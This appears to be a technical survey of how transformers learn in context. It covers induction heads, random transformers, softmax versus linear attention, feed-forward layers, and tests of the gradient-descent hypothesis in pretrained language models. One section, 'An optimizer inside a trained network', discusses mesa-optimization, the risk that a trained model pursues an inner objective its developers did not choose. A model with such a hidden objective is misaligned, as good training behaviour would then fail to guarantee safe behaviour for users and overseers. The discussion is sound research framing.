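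Bietti and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps can build the induction head if they update the output matrix first, then the second layer's key matrix and finally the first layer's. Muşat and colleagues later derived the same order for γ, β and α without freezing any of the three.

The temporary freeze shows that the output matrix must learn before the key matrices, at least in this model. Freezing it throughout training would have shown only that it must learn. In a full transformer, the embeddings and value matrices can change at the same time and might give the key matrices a useful gradient sooner. Bietti and colleagues report similar observations in more complex architectures, which makes it less likely that the order results from their simplifications.

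### Training only the embeddings

Dong and colleagues obtained an induction head without training queries and keys, and Bietti and colleagues obtained one without training embeddings. These results don't show that a model could leave both untrained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all attention and feed-forward layers at random values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding, the matrix that converts final vectors into predictions.

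At a width of 1,024, these two-layer random transformers reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, ten-digit addition, balanced parentheses and retrieval from up to 30 pairs. Their attention patterns on retrieval resembled those of an induction head. When Zhong and Andreas froze the embeddings too and trained only the unembedding, retrieval accuracy fell to 17.7%. Training only the embeddings gave 100%. This is strong evidence that, for retrieval, well-chosen input vectors are enough to make random queries and keys select the right position.

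Zhong and Andreas attribute the result to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network contains many low-dimensional subspaces, and in some of them its layers already perform roughly the required calculation. Training the embeddings moves the inputs into such a subspace. In a further test, random transformers of width 512 had to imitate small target networks, and their error rose sharply as the targets' width grew from 12 to 32.

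Random transformers need far more width than fully trained ones. At a width of 16, a fully trained transformer reached 97.2% on modular addition, while a random one reached 1.3%. On the memorization task, random transformers stored 0.41 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.88 for fully trained ones.

On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the best random transformer had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 after full training, so its perplexity was about 3.6 times as high. It had about 10 million trainable weights, but a fully trained model with 0.7 million did about as well. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and kept to the topic, but they made little sense.

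The scale of the random values also matters. Dong and colleagues found that the random transformer's accuracy on addition fell from 100% with two layers to about 23% with eight or sixteen. In deeper random transformers, the vectors at different positions became increasingly similar, so later layers could hardly distinguish them. MixiT, whose random matrices they had scaled to prevent this, stayed at 100% at all three depths. A failure with random weights may therefore come from how researchers drew them rather than from the lack of training.

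### What a successful ablation shows

Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training develops the mechanisms they found in random transformers or different ones. Neither their experiment nor the frozen query-key model can settle this, because freezing some weights changes the conditions under which the others learn. A simple calculation, not taken from any of the papers, shows the problem.

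Suppose a model predicts q·e·x and the right answer is x, so the product q·e should be 1. Both factors start at 0.5. If both train, gradient flow brings each of them to 1. If q stays frozen at 0.5, e grows to 2 and the final predictions are just as good, so q does not need training. But if both factors are trained and q is then reset to 0.5, every prediction is half of what it should be, because the normally trained model relies on the trained value of q.

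Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, describe the same kind of exchange in transformers. In a single head with full-length keys, replacing Q with the identity and K with QᵀK leaves every attention score unchanged. With several heads, neighbouring layers have to compensate for part of the change, and Karbevski and Mijoski prove that this works only for simplified architectures. Their GPT-style model with identity query matrices and 117 million weights matched the loss of a standard model with 124 million, after they adjusted the scaling of the attention scores. The standard model still uses its query matrices, and removing them without adjusting the other weights would disrupt its attention.

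To find out whether a trained network relies on what a part has learned, researchers can reset that part after training. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports such a test on small fully connected networks that recognized handwritten digits. Resetting the first layer to its random starting weights seriously hurt performance, but resetting any other layer did little harm. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict the damage. A reset can show that a network uses what a part learned, while freezing the part from the start shows whether the network could have learned the task without training it. In the calculation above, resetting q after training does damage, but the network can still learn the task if q is frozen from the start.

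A failed ablation also needs careful interpretation. In tests by Xue and colleagues, input-independent attention more than doubled perplexity when every layer used it. When it alternated with standard attention, perplexity was 39.3, only 3% above the standard model's. The failure therefore showed only that some layers need input-dependent attention.

In the three-number model, α and β belong to the key-query matrices, and the loss stays nearly flat until α and β have grown. In the model of Dong and colleagues, these matrices never change, so the matching has to develop in the vectors that reach them. An induction head in a trained transformer therefore does not show that its key-query weights grew as the three-number model describes. To test that, researchers have to track those weights during training, as Gibson and colleagues did with β and δ.

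## Putting softmax and feed-forward layers back

Researchers can also start from the linear attention layer, whose behaviour on regression is almost completely known, and restore the missing parts one at a time. Softmax changes little on Gaussian regression data, although a single softmax head needs more examples than a linear one. A feed-forward layer makes a clearer difference because it can supply knowledge that attention cannot reliably pass on.

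### When softmax and linear attention agree

Suppose that the prompt is unlimited, so that sums over examples become averages over the distribution of x, and let a = U x′ be the query vector. If the inputs have mean zero and covariance Λ, linear attention applied to the inputs returns the average of x(x·a), which is Λa. Softmax attention returns

[average of x exp(a·x)] / [average of exp(a·x)]

The numerator is the gradient of the denominator with respect to a, so the ratio is the gradient of the denominator's logarithm. For Gaussian inputs, the average of exp(a·x) is exp(aᵀΛa/2). The gradient of its logarithm is Λa, the same as for linear attention.

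The argument extends to the labels because y = w·x. Both kinds of attention return w·Λa, and both predict correctly when vΛU is the identity. The limit that held softmax to 3.9 when the right answer was 6 disappears here because an infinitely long Gaussian prompt contains labels of every size.

Softmax and linear attention no longer agree when x has a different distribution. If x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of exp(ax) is cosh(a), so softmax returns tanh(a), while linear attention still returns a.

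| Query a | Linear attention | Softmax, standard Gaussian inputs | Softmax, inputs of ±1 | Gaussian examples in effective use, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0997 | 990 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 370 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 18 |

The last column shows the drawback of large scores, which is that softmax effectively averages over fewer examples. It uses an approximation that Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) derive in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*. With N standard Gaussian examples, softmax averages over roughly N·exp(−|a|²) of them, because most of the weight goes to the few inputs that point in the direction of a. At a = 2, softmax and linear attention agree only if the prompt is long enough for 2% of its examples to give a reliable average.

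In a long prompt, the two kinds of attention agree on linear labels when the scores are small or the inputs are Gaussian. With other labels, they can differ even at small scores because the softmax output also includes the average label. For y = x² and standard Gaussian inputs, softmax attention returns 1 + a², while linear attention returns 0.

In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2026) prove that with N examples in the prompt, the average squared difference between the softmax output and its unlimited-prompt value is at most a constant times ln N / N^c. Similar bounds hold for the gradients. The exponent c depends on the weights and the dimension and may be small, so the bounds guarantee close agreement for long enough prompts but don't give the number of examples needed.

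The gradient bounds let Boursier and Boyer extend training results to softmax. They use the same starting weights as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett and allow any invertible input covariance. Gradient flow then brings a softmax layer arbitrarily close to the best possible predictor if the prompts are long enough. The theorem gives no rate either. In their experiments with D = 5, linear attention always had the lower error, but the gap narrowed as the prompts grew longer.

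The agreement also means that softmax shares a weakness of linear attention. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, study inputs made of two kinds of data, such as an image and its caption. Both are noisy views of one hidden quantity, which also determines the label. The strength and direction of this shared signal change from prompt to prompt, so the input covariance does too.

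There is a proof that no single attention layer converges to the best predictor as the prompt grows, whether it uses linear attention or any finite number of softmax heads. A linear model with many layers can, even with restricted weights. Softmax alone is therefore unlikely to explain how a GPT-2-style model handles covariances that vary between prompts.

### One softmax head or two

Chen and colleagues proved the first convergence result for training several softmax heads together. In their task, each label is a list of numbers, and each number depends on its own group of input directions. They trained separate key, query, value and output matrices by gradient flow on the population loss. After a plateau, the loss drops suddenly, and each number in the label ends up predicted by a single head, the one that started with the largest output weight for that number.

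If the key and query weights all start at size ε, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to 1/ε². Rawal and DeWeese's rule gives the same scaling for a network with four small factors, so restoring softmax doesn't seem to change how the plateau's length depends on ε.

The trained heads are less accurate than linear ones, and a rough calculation shows why. Take a single label with standard Gaussian inputs, let |w|² average 1, and let the head score each example by ω xᵢ·x′. The head then returns ω w·x′ plus a random error with variance of about exp(Dω²)/N. To predict w·x′, the value weights have to scale the output up by 1/ω, which raises the variance to

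exp(Dω²) / (Nω²)

A small ω needs a large scale factor, while a large ω makes the head rely on few examples. The best compromise is ω = 1/√D, and Chen and colleagues found that training reaches this value. The variance at this value is eD/N, compared with about D/N for the linear layer, so one softmax head needs roughly 2.7 times as many examples to do as well.

A second head removes this penalty. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained softmax layers from random starting weights, with D = 5, N = 40 and a noise variance of 0.1. A single head learned ω ≈ 0.52, near 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Two heads learned small key-query weights of opposite sign, about 0.13 and −0.13, with output weights of 3.5 and −3.5.

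Let γ be the size of the key-query weights and μ the size of the output weights. For small γ, the softmax weights of the two heads are approximately

(1/N) [1 ± γ (xᵢ − x̄)·x′]

where x̄ is the average input in the prompt. Subtracting one head's output from the other's cancels the 1 and leaves

ŷ ≈ 2μγ · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x′

This is a gradient step of size 2μγ on centred inputs. In long prompts with mean-zero inputs, x̄ is close to zero, so two softmax heads together approximate one linear head.

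For example, suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, the labels are 0, 2 and 4, and the new input is 4, so the right answer is 8. With γ = 0.05, the positive head gives the examples weights of 0.269, 0.329 and 0.402 and returns 2.265. The negative head reverses the weights and returns 1.735. Multiplying the difference of 0.530 by μ = 15 gives 7.95. Without scaling, a single head could not return more than the largest label, 4. Multiplying the positive head's output by 30 would not help, because it would also multiply the average label of 2 and give about 68.

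The pair of heads that He and colleagues trained takes a step of size 0.887, close to the 0.879 their theory predicts. A model with four heads learned the same predictor as the pair, with two heads sharing the negative role and one left unused. He and colleagues explain these patterns using an approximate loss for small weights, but they do not fully prove that training from random weights produces them.

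Chen and colleagues could not have found such a pair because they start each head with equal key and query weights. Gradient flow keeps these weights equal, so their product ω can never become negative. When more than one head is available, the factor of 2.7 therefore comes from their starting weights, not from softmax itself.

He and colleagues also report that softmax does better on long prompts. Their softmax models, trained on prompts of 40 examples, kept improving as test prompts grew to 100, while linear attention got worse beyond 40. This is because softmax divides by a sum over the examples present, while their linear layer keeps the factor 1/40 at every length.

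In their setting, the one-layer formulas give an error of 0.14 for the best linear layer at 40 examples, not counting label noise. If the divisor stays fixed, the error at 100 examples is 1.62, worse than the error of 1 from guessing zero. If the layer divides by 100 instead, the error is 0.07. Softmax automatically makes this correction, which theorists usually build into linear attention by hand.

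To separate the effect of the division in softmax from that of the exponential, He and colleagues also replaced the exponential with 1 + Cx, (1 + Cx)² and 1 + tanh x, but still divided by the sum. All these models learned one positive and one negative head, took steps of size 0.88 to 1.01, and handled longer prompts well, so the division matters more than the exponential on this task.

### A classification task that favours softmax

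Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, chose a task on which the exponential does matter. For each prompt, they draw one hidden prototype per class at random from the unit sphere. Every input also lies on the sphere and belongs to the class of the nearest prototype. Each class has the same number of examples, so a model can't succeed by picking the most common label.

One linear attention layer can again take a gradient step from zero, now on the cross-entropy loss. Its score for a class is proportional to the dot product of x′ with the average of that class's examples. Softmax attention weights each example by exp(xᵢ·x′/σ²) and divides by the total. If the inputs lie on the unit sphere, this weight depends only on the distance between xᵢ and x′. Nearby examples count most, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The softmax layer therefore takes a gradient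 step in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel, with a step size that varies with the prompt.

A small example on a circle, not from the paper, shows how the linear step can misclassify a query. Three classes have prototypes at −20°, 20° and 60°, so the middle class covers only 0° to 40°, while the third covers 40° to 200°. A query at 60° coincides with the third prototype and so belongs to the third class. But the middle class's examples lie close together and average to a vector of length 0.98 at 20°, while the third class's examples are spread out and average to a vector of length 0.71 at 120°. The linear scores are therefore 0.75 for the middle class and 0.35 for the correct one. Softmax with σ = 0.22, or about 13°, favours the correct class by roughly four to one.

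With five classes, 100 examples and D = 5, the trained linear layer's predictions closely matched those of a gradient step, and the softmax layer's closely matched those of a kernel step. To see which property of softmax helped, Dragutinović and colleagues compared two intermediate models. A softmax layer with σ fixed at 1 gained little from its variable step size. A kernel step with a well-chosen σ but a constant step size was nearly as accurate as full softmax, although its loss was higher. The learned width σ therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. The variable step size seems to help the model be confident on easy prompts without being overconfident on hard ones.

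Some of their softmax layers instead learned to attend to the examples farthest from the query and use those examples' labels to rule out classes. A single head can thus play the negative role that one of the two heads played in regression.

The softmax advantage here is consistent with the Gaussian result, because the class labels are not linear functions of the inputs. It shows that whether linear attention is a good substitute for softmax attention can depend on the task.

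### Hidden coefficients with a non-zero average

Most regression studies draw w from a distribution centred on zero, so zero is a model's best guess before it has seen any examples. Real tasks often have something in common, which corresponds to a non-zero average w̄. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* proves that when the average is non-zero, linear attention alone has an extra error that no choice of weights can remove at a given prompt length.

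The case D = 1 shows where the error comes from. Suppose x is standard Gaussian, w has mean 10 and variance 1, and the layer gets 20 noiseless examples. Everything that attention contributes is multiplied by s, the average of xᵢ² in the prompt, which varies randomly around 1. The layer could learn in training that w is usually near 10, but it can only use this through a multiple of 10·s·x′. The part of its prediction based on the mean of w is therefore as noisy as the part estimated from the examples.

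The best linear attention layer has an expected squared error of 101 × 2/22, or about 9.2. Always answering 10x′, without using the examples, gives an error of 1. The best single gradient step from 10, which uses the examples only to estimate the deviation from 10, lowers the error to 2/22, or about 0.09.

A linear feed-forward layer after the attention layer makes such a step possible. The attention layer computes two results for the new input. In the label slot it puts the usual weighted average of labels, (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀ G x′). In the input slots it subtracts the matching average of the inputs from x′. The feed-forward layer then takes the dot product of the input slots with a trained vector β and adds it to the label slot:

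ŷ = β·x′ + (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)(xᵢᵀ G x′)

This is one gradient step starting from β instead of zero. The term β·x′ reaches the output through the residual stream, without passing through the random averages. The paper proves that the lowest error of the combined block does not depend on w̄, and that every block that achieves this error effectively takes such a step. It also proves that gradient flow can train β and G in the formula above, but does not prove this for the block's separate weight matrices.

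Without the feed-forward layer, the error is higher by at least 2 w̄ᵀΛw̄ / (3(N + 1)). The difference shrinks as prompts get longer, so attention alone can learn the task given enough examples. For a fixed prompt length, the difference grows with the square of w̄.

The same pattern appeared in six-layer GPT-2-style models with softmax, trained on 40 noiseless examples with D = 20. When w averaged zero, the loss was 0.003 with feed-forward layers and 0.024 without them. When every coordinate of w averaged 10, it was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without. The theorem covers only a single linear layer, so this result does not strictly follow from it, but neither softmax nor the extra layers made up for the missing feed-forward layers.

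In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried other ways to repair linear attention. They found that adding heads is not enough. They proved that the lowest possible error stops falling beyond D + 1 heads, and in their experiments a gap remained between linear attention and the gradient step from w̄.

They instead replace the usual zero in the new label's slot with a trained first guess. If the guess is w̄·x′ and the value matrix subtracts w̄·xᵢ from each label, a single head takes exactly the gradient step from w̄. This has the same effect as the linear feed-forward layer but changes the input instead of adding a layer.

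Another of their theorems seems wrong. It states that no weights make the gradient vanish when the prompt is unlimited and the average is non-zero. But in their noiseless setting, an ordinary gradient step from zero then predicts every label exactly, so the error is zero and the gradient must be too. The case for a trained first guess rests on finite prompts, where it does make a difference.

Xie and colleagues also gave existing language models an initial guess and report better performance on a task that measures how similar texts are in meaning. They describe this as a proof of concept. But a guess gives the model information about the answer, which could help whatever method the model uses. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that the model takes a gradient step from the guess.

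### What non-linear feed-forward layers add

With a linear feed-forward layer, the prediction is still linear in x′ once the examples are fixed, so the model cannot fit a non-linear rule. In *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, Demir and Doğan (2025) put a non-linear feed-forward network after a linear attention layer and use labels that are a non-linear function of w·x plus noise.

The network receives all the products of a coordinate of x′ with a coordinate of b, where b is the average of yᵢxᵢ. It also receives the products of x′ with the average squared label. Suppose that y = max(0, w·x) and the inputs are standard Gaussian. In a long prompt, b is close to w/2, so a hidden unit that adds up the products of matching coordinates computes x′·b, which is about half of w·x′. Setting negative values to zero and doubling the rest then gives approximately the right answer, which attention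 alone can't do because its prediction is linear in x′.

Demir and Doğan prove that, in high dimensions, this model has the same error on new tasks as a polynomial of limited degree in the same products. They use the polynomial, which is much easier to analyse, to compare models and data sources. They show that the non-linear network outperforms linear attention on non-linear tasks. Training data from several sources helps most when it has little noise and when its inputs and tasks favour some directions over others.

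Demir and Doğan's proof relies on a simplified training procedure. The network's first layer, which also absorbs the attention weights, takes a single gradient step, and ridge regression on fresh data then fits the second layer. The proof also restricts the step size and the covariance of the attention layer's output. They list these restrictions as limitations, although their simulations and an experiment on the sentiment of texts in several languages suggest that some could be relaxed. The result gives a reason to expect feed-forward layers to help with curved rules, but it does not describe how attention and feed-forward layers learn together over many steps.

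Placing the feed-forward network after attention also limits it, because it can't recover information that attention has already averaged away. For example, when y = (w·x)² and the inputs are Gaussian, x and −x have the same label, so the products yᵢxᵢ average to zero. The size of w can still be estimated from the average squared label, but b contains almost no information about the direction of w.

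A feed-forward layer before attention could help by changing what attention averages. For instance, it could compute the products of each example's input coordinates. Multiplying each label by those products and averaging over the examples would reveal w up to its sign, which is enough to predict (w·x′)². In the memorizing circuit for Markov chains, the first feed-forward layer similarly gave each pair of states its own code before attention averaged the codes. Feed-forward layers thus affect both what attention can combine across examples and what the model can do with the result.

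## Testing the theory on pretrained language models

The strongest claim researchers have drawn from simplified models is that language models learn in context by gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) singles out a paper by Dai and colleagues from the same year as the one that extends this claim to full language models. Dai and colleagues argued that demonstrations in a prompt affect a GPT model much as fine-tuning on them would.

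Dai and colleagues use "gradient descent" in a different sense from the one that applied to the linear attention layer. That layer fits a small model, the list of coefficients ŵ, which exists only in its activations. Dai and colleagues claim that the transformer itself is fitted, as if its own weights had changed. Deutch and colleagues call this the strong correspondence, and evidence that a transformer fits a small model in its activations is not evidence for it.

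### An optimizer inside a trained network

Alignment researchers took an interest in the theory because a network that runs an optimizer internally would be a case of mesa-optimization, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for training that produces a model which itself performs optimization. Developers choose the training objective but not the model's inner objective. If the two differ, good behaviour during training doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

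von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for such an optimizer in models that only predict the next element of a sequence. Most of their sequences follow a simple rule: multiply the current vector sᵢ by a hidden matrix and add noise to get sᵢ₊₁. The matrix is new in every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the vectors so far. The natural inner objective at position t is

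L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φ sᵢ‖², summed over the pairs seen so far

where Φ is an estimate of the hidden matrix. When the researchers packed neighbouring vectors together in advance, one trained linear attention layer took a single gradient step on this objective almost exactly.

They then trained softmax transformers with feed-forward layers, no packing and up to seven layers. The first layer learned to combine each vector with the one before it, which is also the first step of an induction head. From the second layer on, a linear attention layer could replace a softmax layer with little loss if the vectors had enough dimensions. As the context grew, the errors of models with three and seven layers fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of a gradient-based algorithm that also rescales the inputs to converge faster. The researchers had tuned this algorithm for low error, not for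 resemblance to the transformer, which makes the match more convincing.

These models could also solve linear regression prompts, although they had never trained on any. Their error first rose and then fell as examples were added. It rose because the copying step correctly pairs each input with its label but also pairs each label with the unrelated input that follows. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise.

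*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first vector of each training sequence comes from a suitable distribution. That step recovers the true rule only under a stronger condition, so a network can contain an optimizer that gives wrong answers.

All of this is mesa-optimization in a narrow sense. The inner objective is a prediction error over the current sequence, which is nearly the same as the training loss, and there is no sign that the models have an aim their developers didn't choose. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their models as a toy example and point out that the continuous vectors they use are very different from language.

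### A resemblance that holds for any layer

The case for language models began with a piece of algebra. Suppose a prompt contains demonstrations followed by a question, and drop the softmax. The attention output for a query vector q is then

(W₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q

where W₀ collects the contributions of the question's own tokens and the sum runs over the demonstration tokens. A linear layer with weights W₀ that takes a gradient step on some examples computes

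(W₀ + Σⱼ eⱼ xⱼᵀ) q

where xⱼ is the input of example j and eⱼ is its error signal, the downhill gradient at the layer's output times the step size. If we match keys with inputs and values with error signals, attention looks like a weight update.

As with the single layer on regression, though, this comparison works whatever the weights are. It is informative about a trained model only if the model's value vectors behave like error signals. For a squared error, eⱼ = η(yⱼ − W₀xⱼ), which is zero when the layer already predicts the example correctly, so that example has no effect. The design of attention doesn't require the value vector to be zero for such an example.

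Dai and colleagues also measured real GPT models, and found that demonstrations and fine-tuning changed the activations in directions more similar than expected by chance. But they designed the fine-tuning to resemble in-context learning, by changing only the key and value matrices and taking one step per example, in the order of the prompt. A random change is also a weak baseline. It usually makes a model worse, while demonstrations and fine-tuning both improve its answers, so their effects could be similar even if they work by different mechanisms.

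The tasks differ as well. Examples in a language prompt may only trigger a skill the model already has, as with the French word pairs at the start, whereas a regression prompt contains all the information the model has about w. A theory of how models fit w may therefore explain little about how they recognize a familiar task.

### Weights that could and weights that do

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) separates two claims that earlier work often conflated. The first is that *some* transformer weights make a prompt act like gradient descent on a given task. The hand-built layer proves this, and models trained on regression confirm that training can find such weights. The second is that pretraining on ordinary text produces weights that do this for any well-defined task. Shen and colleagues concede that the second claim is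 very broad and that a narrower version, limited to certain tasks or numbers of examples, might hold.

The first test compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model. If inputs and labels each take 4,096 numbers, the width of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built key and query matrices are zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix are zero. LLaMA-7B has far fewer entries close to zero.

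This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, if a 2×2 key-query product has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns all four entries into 1/2. The layer still computes the same scores for the rotated vectors. The rank of the matrix stays at 1, so comparing ranks would be fairer. In the hand-built layer, the rank of the key-query product is half the width.

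Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. Its weights kept changing while its accuracy when given examples in the prompt stayed almost the same. They conclude that an argument about one set of weights can't settle whether models learn in context by gradient descent. That is right, but many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm, so the changing weights aren't evidence against gradient descent either.

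### Eight examples in ten orders

Shen and colleagues' test of example order is harder to dismiss. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order can't affect the result. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a collection of news items labeled by topic, in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples with gradient descent, SGD and Adam. The in-context predictions varied much more than those of any fine-tuned model. The result was the same for GPT-J and Alibaba's Qwen-7B.

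In-context learning in these models is therefore not full-batch gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in the fine-tuning of Dai and colleagues. Shen and colleagues' comparison with SGD does not clearly answer this reply, even though they used batches as small as a single example. They trained for 200 passes over the examples and measured the effect of order only every 20 passes, by which time most of it may have gone.

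A small calculation, not taken from either paper, shows how quickly this can happen. Let the rule be y = x₁ + x₂. The examples are (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label 2, and the new input is (0, 1), so the right answer is 1. Start from zero and take one step of size 1/2 for each example:

| Passes over the two examples | Prediction, (1, 0) first | Prediction, (1, 1) first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
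| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 |

A transformer makes only one pass through its layers, so the first row is the more relevant comparison. The fine-tuned models were measured at a stage more like that of the last row.

The causal mask is another source of order effects. In a single masked linear layer, the new input receives a sum over all examples, so order makes no difference. With more layers, each example's label is corrected using only the examples before it, so order matters. Von Oswald and colleagues note that stacking their gradient layers under a mask gives a biased and probably slower form of gradient descent. The order test therefore rules out textbook gradient descent, but not the version that a masked transformer could most easily implement.

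### Similarity scores and an untrained control

Shen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or the value matrix of a single layer, then looked at the ten most probable next tokens. These tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, reaching 42% accuracy on AGNews with eight examples and 69% with 512.

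The low overlap between in-context learning and fine-tuning doesn't rule out that in-context learning works by gradient descent. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also overlapped little, even though gradient descent had trained them all. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not search all possible subsets of weights for a small implicit model.

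Deutch and colleagues revisited the original measurements with the same 1.3-billion-weight language model. The score for each attention layer is the cosine similarity between the change that demonstrations cause in the layer's output and the change that fine-tuning causes. Dai and colleagues had scaled all outputs to length one before subtracting the original output. This leaves part of the original output in both changes, so two unrelated random changes can score 0.25. Without the scaling, the average score over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

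The more informative step was adding an untrained transformer as a control. An untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity found in it can't come from a learned optimizer. The table gives the corrected scores for five datasets. The last two columns apply the same comparison to changes in the attention scores before softmax.

| Dataset | Layer outputs, trained | Layer outputs, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
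|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The similarities were all low. For layer outputs, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of the five datasets. For attention scores, the trained model scored higher on three, by a clear margin on SST5. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score higher, which fits the results for layer outputs but not those for attention scores.

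Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the strong correspondence. Fine-tuning changes each layer using gradients that come back from all later layers, but during in-context learning, a layer can use only what earlier layers have already computed. They therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. The variant also makes much larger updates, which may account for some of the gain. These similarity scores are based on the assumption that every layer performs gradient descent on the transformer's own weights, so they don't test whether a few layers fit a small model to the examples.

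### Curves, and examples that add up

Recent studies mostly examine what language models do with examples, without assuming an answer. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used a task close to regression. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves, and wrote up to 49 noisy points from each curve into a prompt. Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, had to predict the next value.

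Akata and colleagues compared the models with two simple methods. Gaussian-process regression assumes the type of curve in advance and is ideal given that assumption. The nearest-neighbour rule returns the value of the closest example. As examples accumulated, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression and stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. So the models weren't merely copying the most similar example, as a simple induction head would. A single linear attention layer on the raw numbers can't explain the result either, because the curves are nonlinear but its prediction is linear in the new input. A gradient step in a kernel's feature space could produce such predictions, but so could other forms of smoothing.

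Low error on one family of functions is weak evidence about the method a model uses. Hill and colleagues' transformers did well on familiar linear functions and failed only when inputs or coefficients pointed in directions missing from their training. A comparable test is difficult to run on a language model, because nobody can easily tell which functions were missing from its training text.

In many tasks, a small set of attention heads produces a function vector, a direction in activation space that represents the task. When researchers add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model often performs the task anyway. Several groups, including Yin and Steinhardt (2025), located these heads by copying activations from one prompt to another. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasing the heads' output makes in-context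 learning collapse.

Wang and colleagues studied how the vector forms, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They masked the attention so that the last position could see only one example and the question, which gave them a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors came close to the vector of the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The weights depended only on an example's place in the prompt and were the same for a whole batch of prompts. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples restored most of the accuracy that adding the full prompt's vector did.

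This finding is consistent with the simplified theory, because a gradient step from zero weights is also a sum over examples. But every attention head outputs a weighted sum over positions, and many other methods would also look additive.

A single linear attention layer can't adjust an example's contribution, yᵢ(xᵢᵀ U x′), based on the other examples, but the heads in the pretrained models could. Some prompts contained ambiguous examples, which fit two rules at once, such as copying a word and changing its letters. When two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, the heads paid more attention to the clear ones. This preference became stronger when the examples could attend to one another, and most of the benefit came through the keys and queries.

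### Which matrices to fine-tune

A simplified model can be useful even if it doesn't describe the mechanism accurately, as long as it predicts what happens when someone changes a real model. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) use linear attention this way in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*. Developers often fine-tune a language model to do a task without examples in the prompt, because shorter prompts take less compute. This can damage the model's ability to learn from examples, and Lee and colleagues ask which matrices are responsible.

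They start with a linear layer trained on many kinds of regression prompts and fine-tune it on one task, w₀, with no examples in the prompt. The layer is nearly the same as the one analysed earlier, except that each column also contains a constant 1 and the new input can attend to itself.

If fine-tuning updates all the matrices, the best solution gives every position the same attention score and lets the value matrix compute w₀·x. Without examples, the new input x′ is the only position, and the answer is exact. With N examples, the layer averages over N + 1 positions, so the new input contributes only w₀·x′/(N + 1), and the other terms average out to zero. The prediction therefore approaches zero as the prompt gets longer, even on the task the layer was fine-tuned for.

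If fine-tuning updates only the value matrix, the key-query matrix stays at Λ⁻¹, which in-context learning needs. Without examples, the layer can then output only a multiple of (w₀·x′)(x′ᵀΛ⁻¹x′), which roughly approximates w₀·x′. The best coefficient is 1/(D + 4). Given a long prompt for a task w, the layer predicts with w + w₀/(D + 4) instead of w, so fine-tuning leaves a small bias.

The errors below follow from their formulas for D = 5, leaving out label noise, on a scale where always guessing zero has an error of 1:

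| Fine-tuning | Task w₀, no examples | Task w₀, unlimited examples | Opposite task −w₀, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All matrices | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
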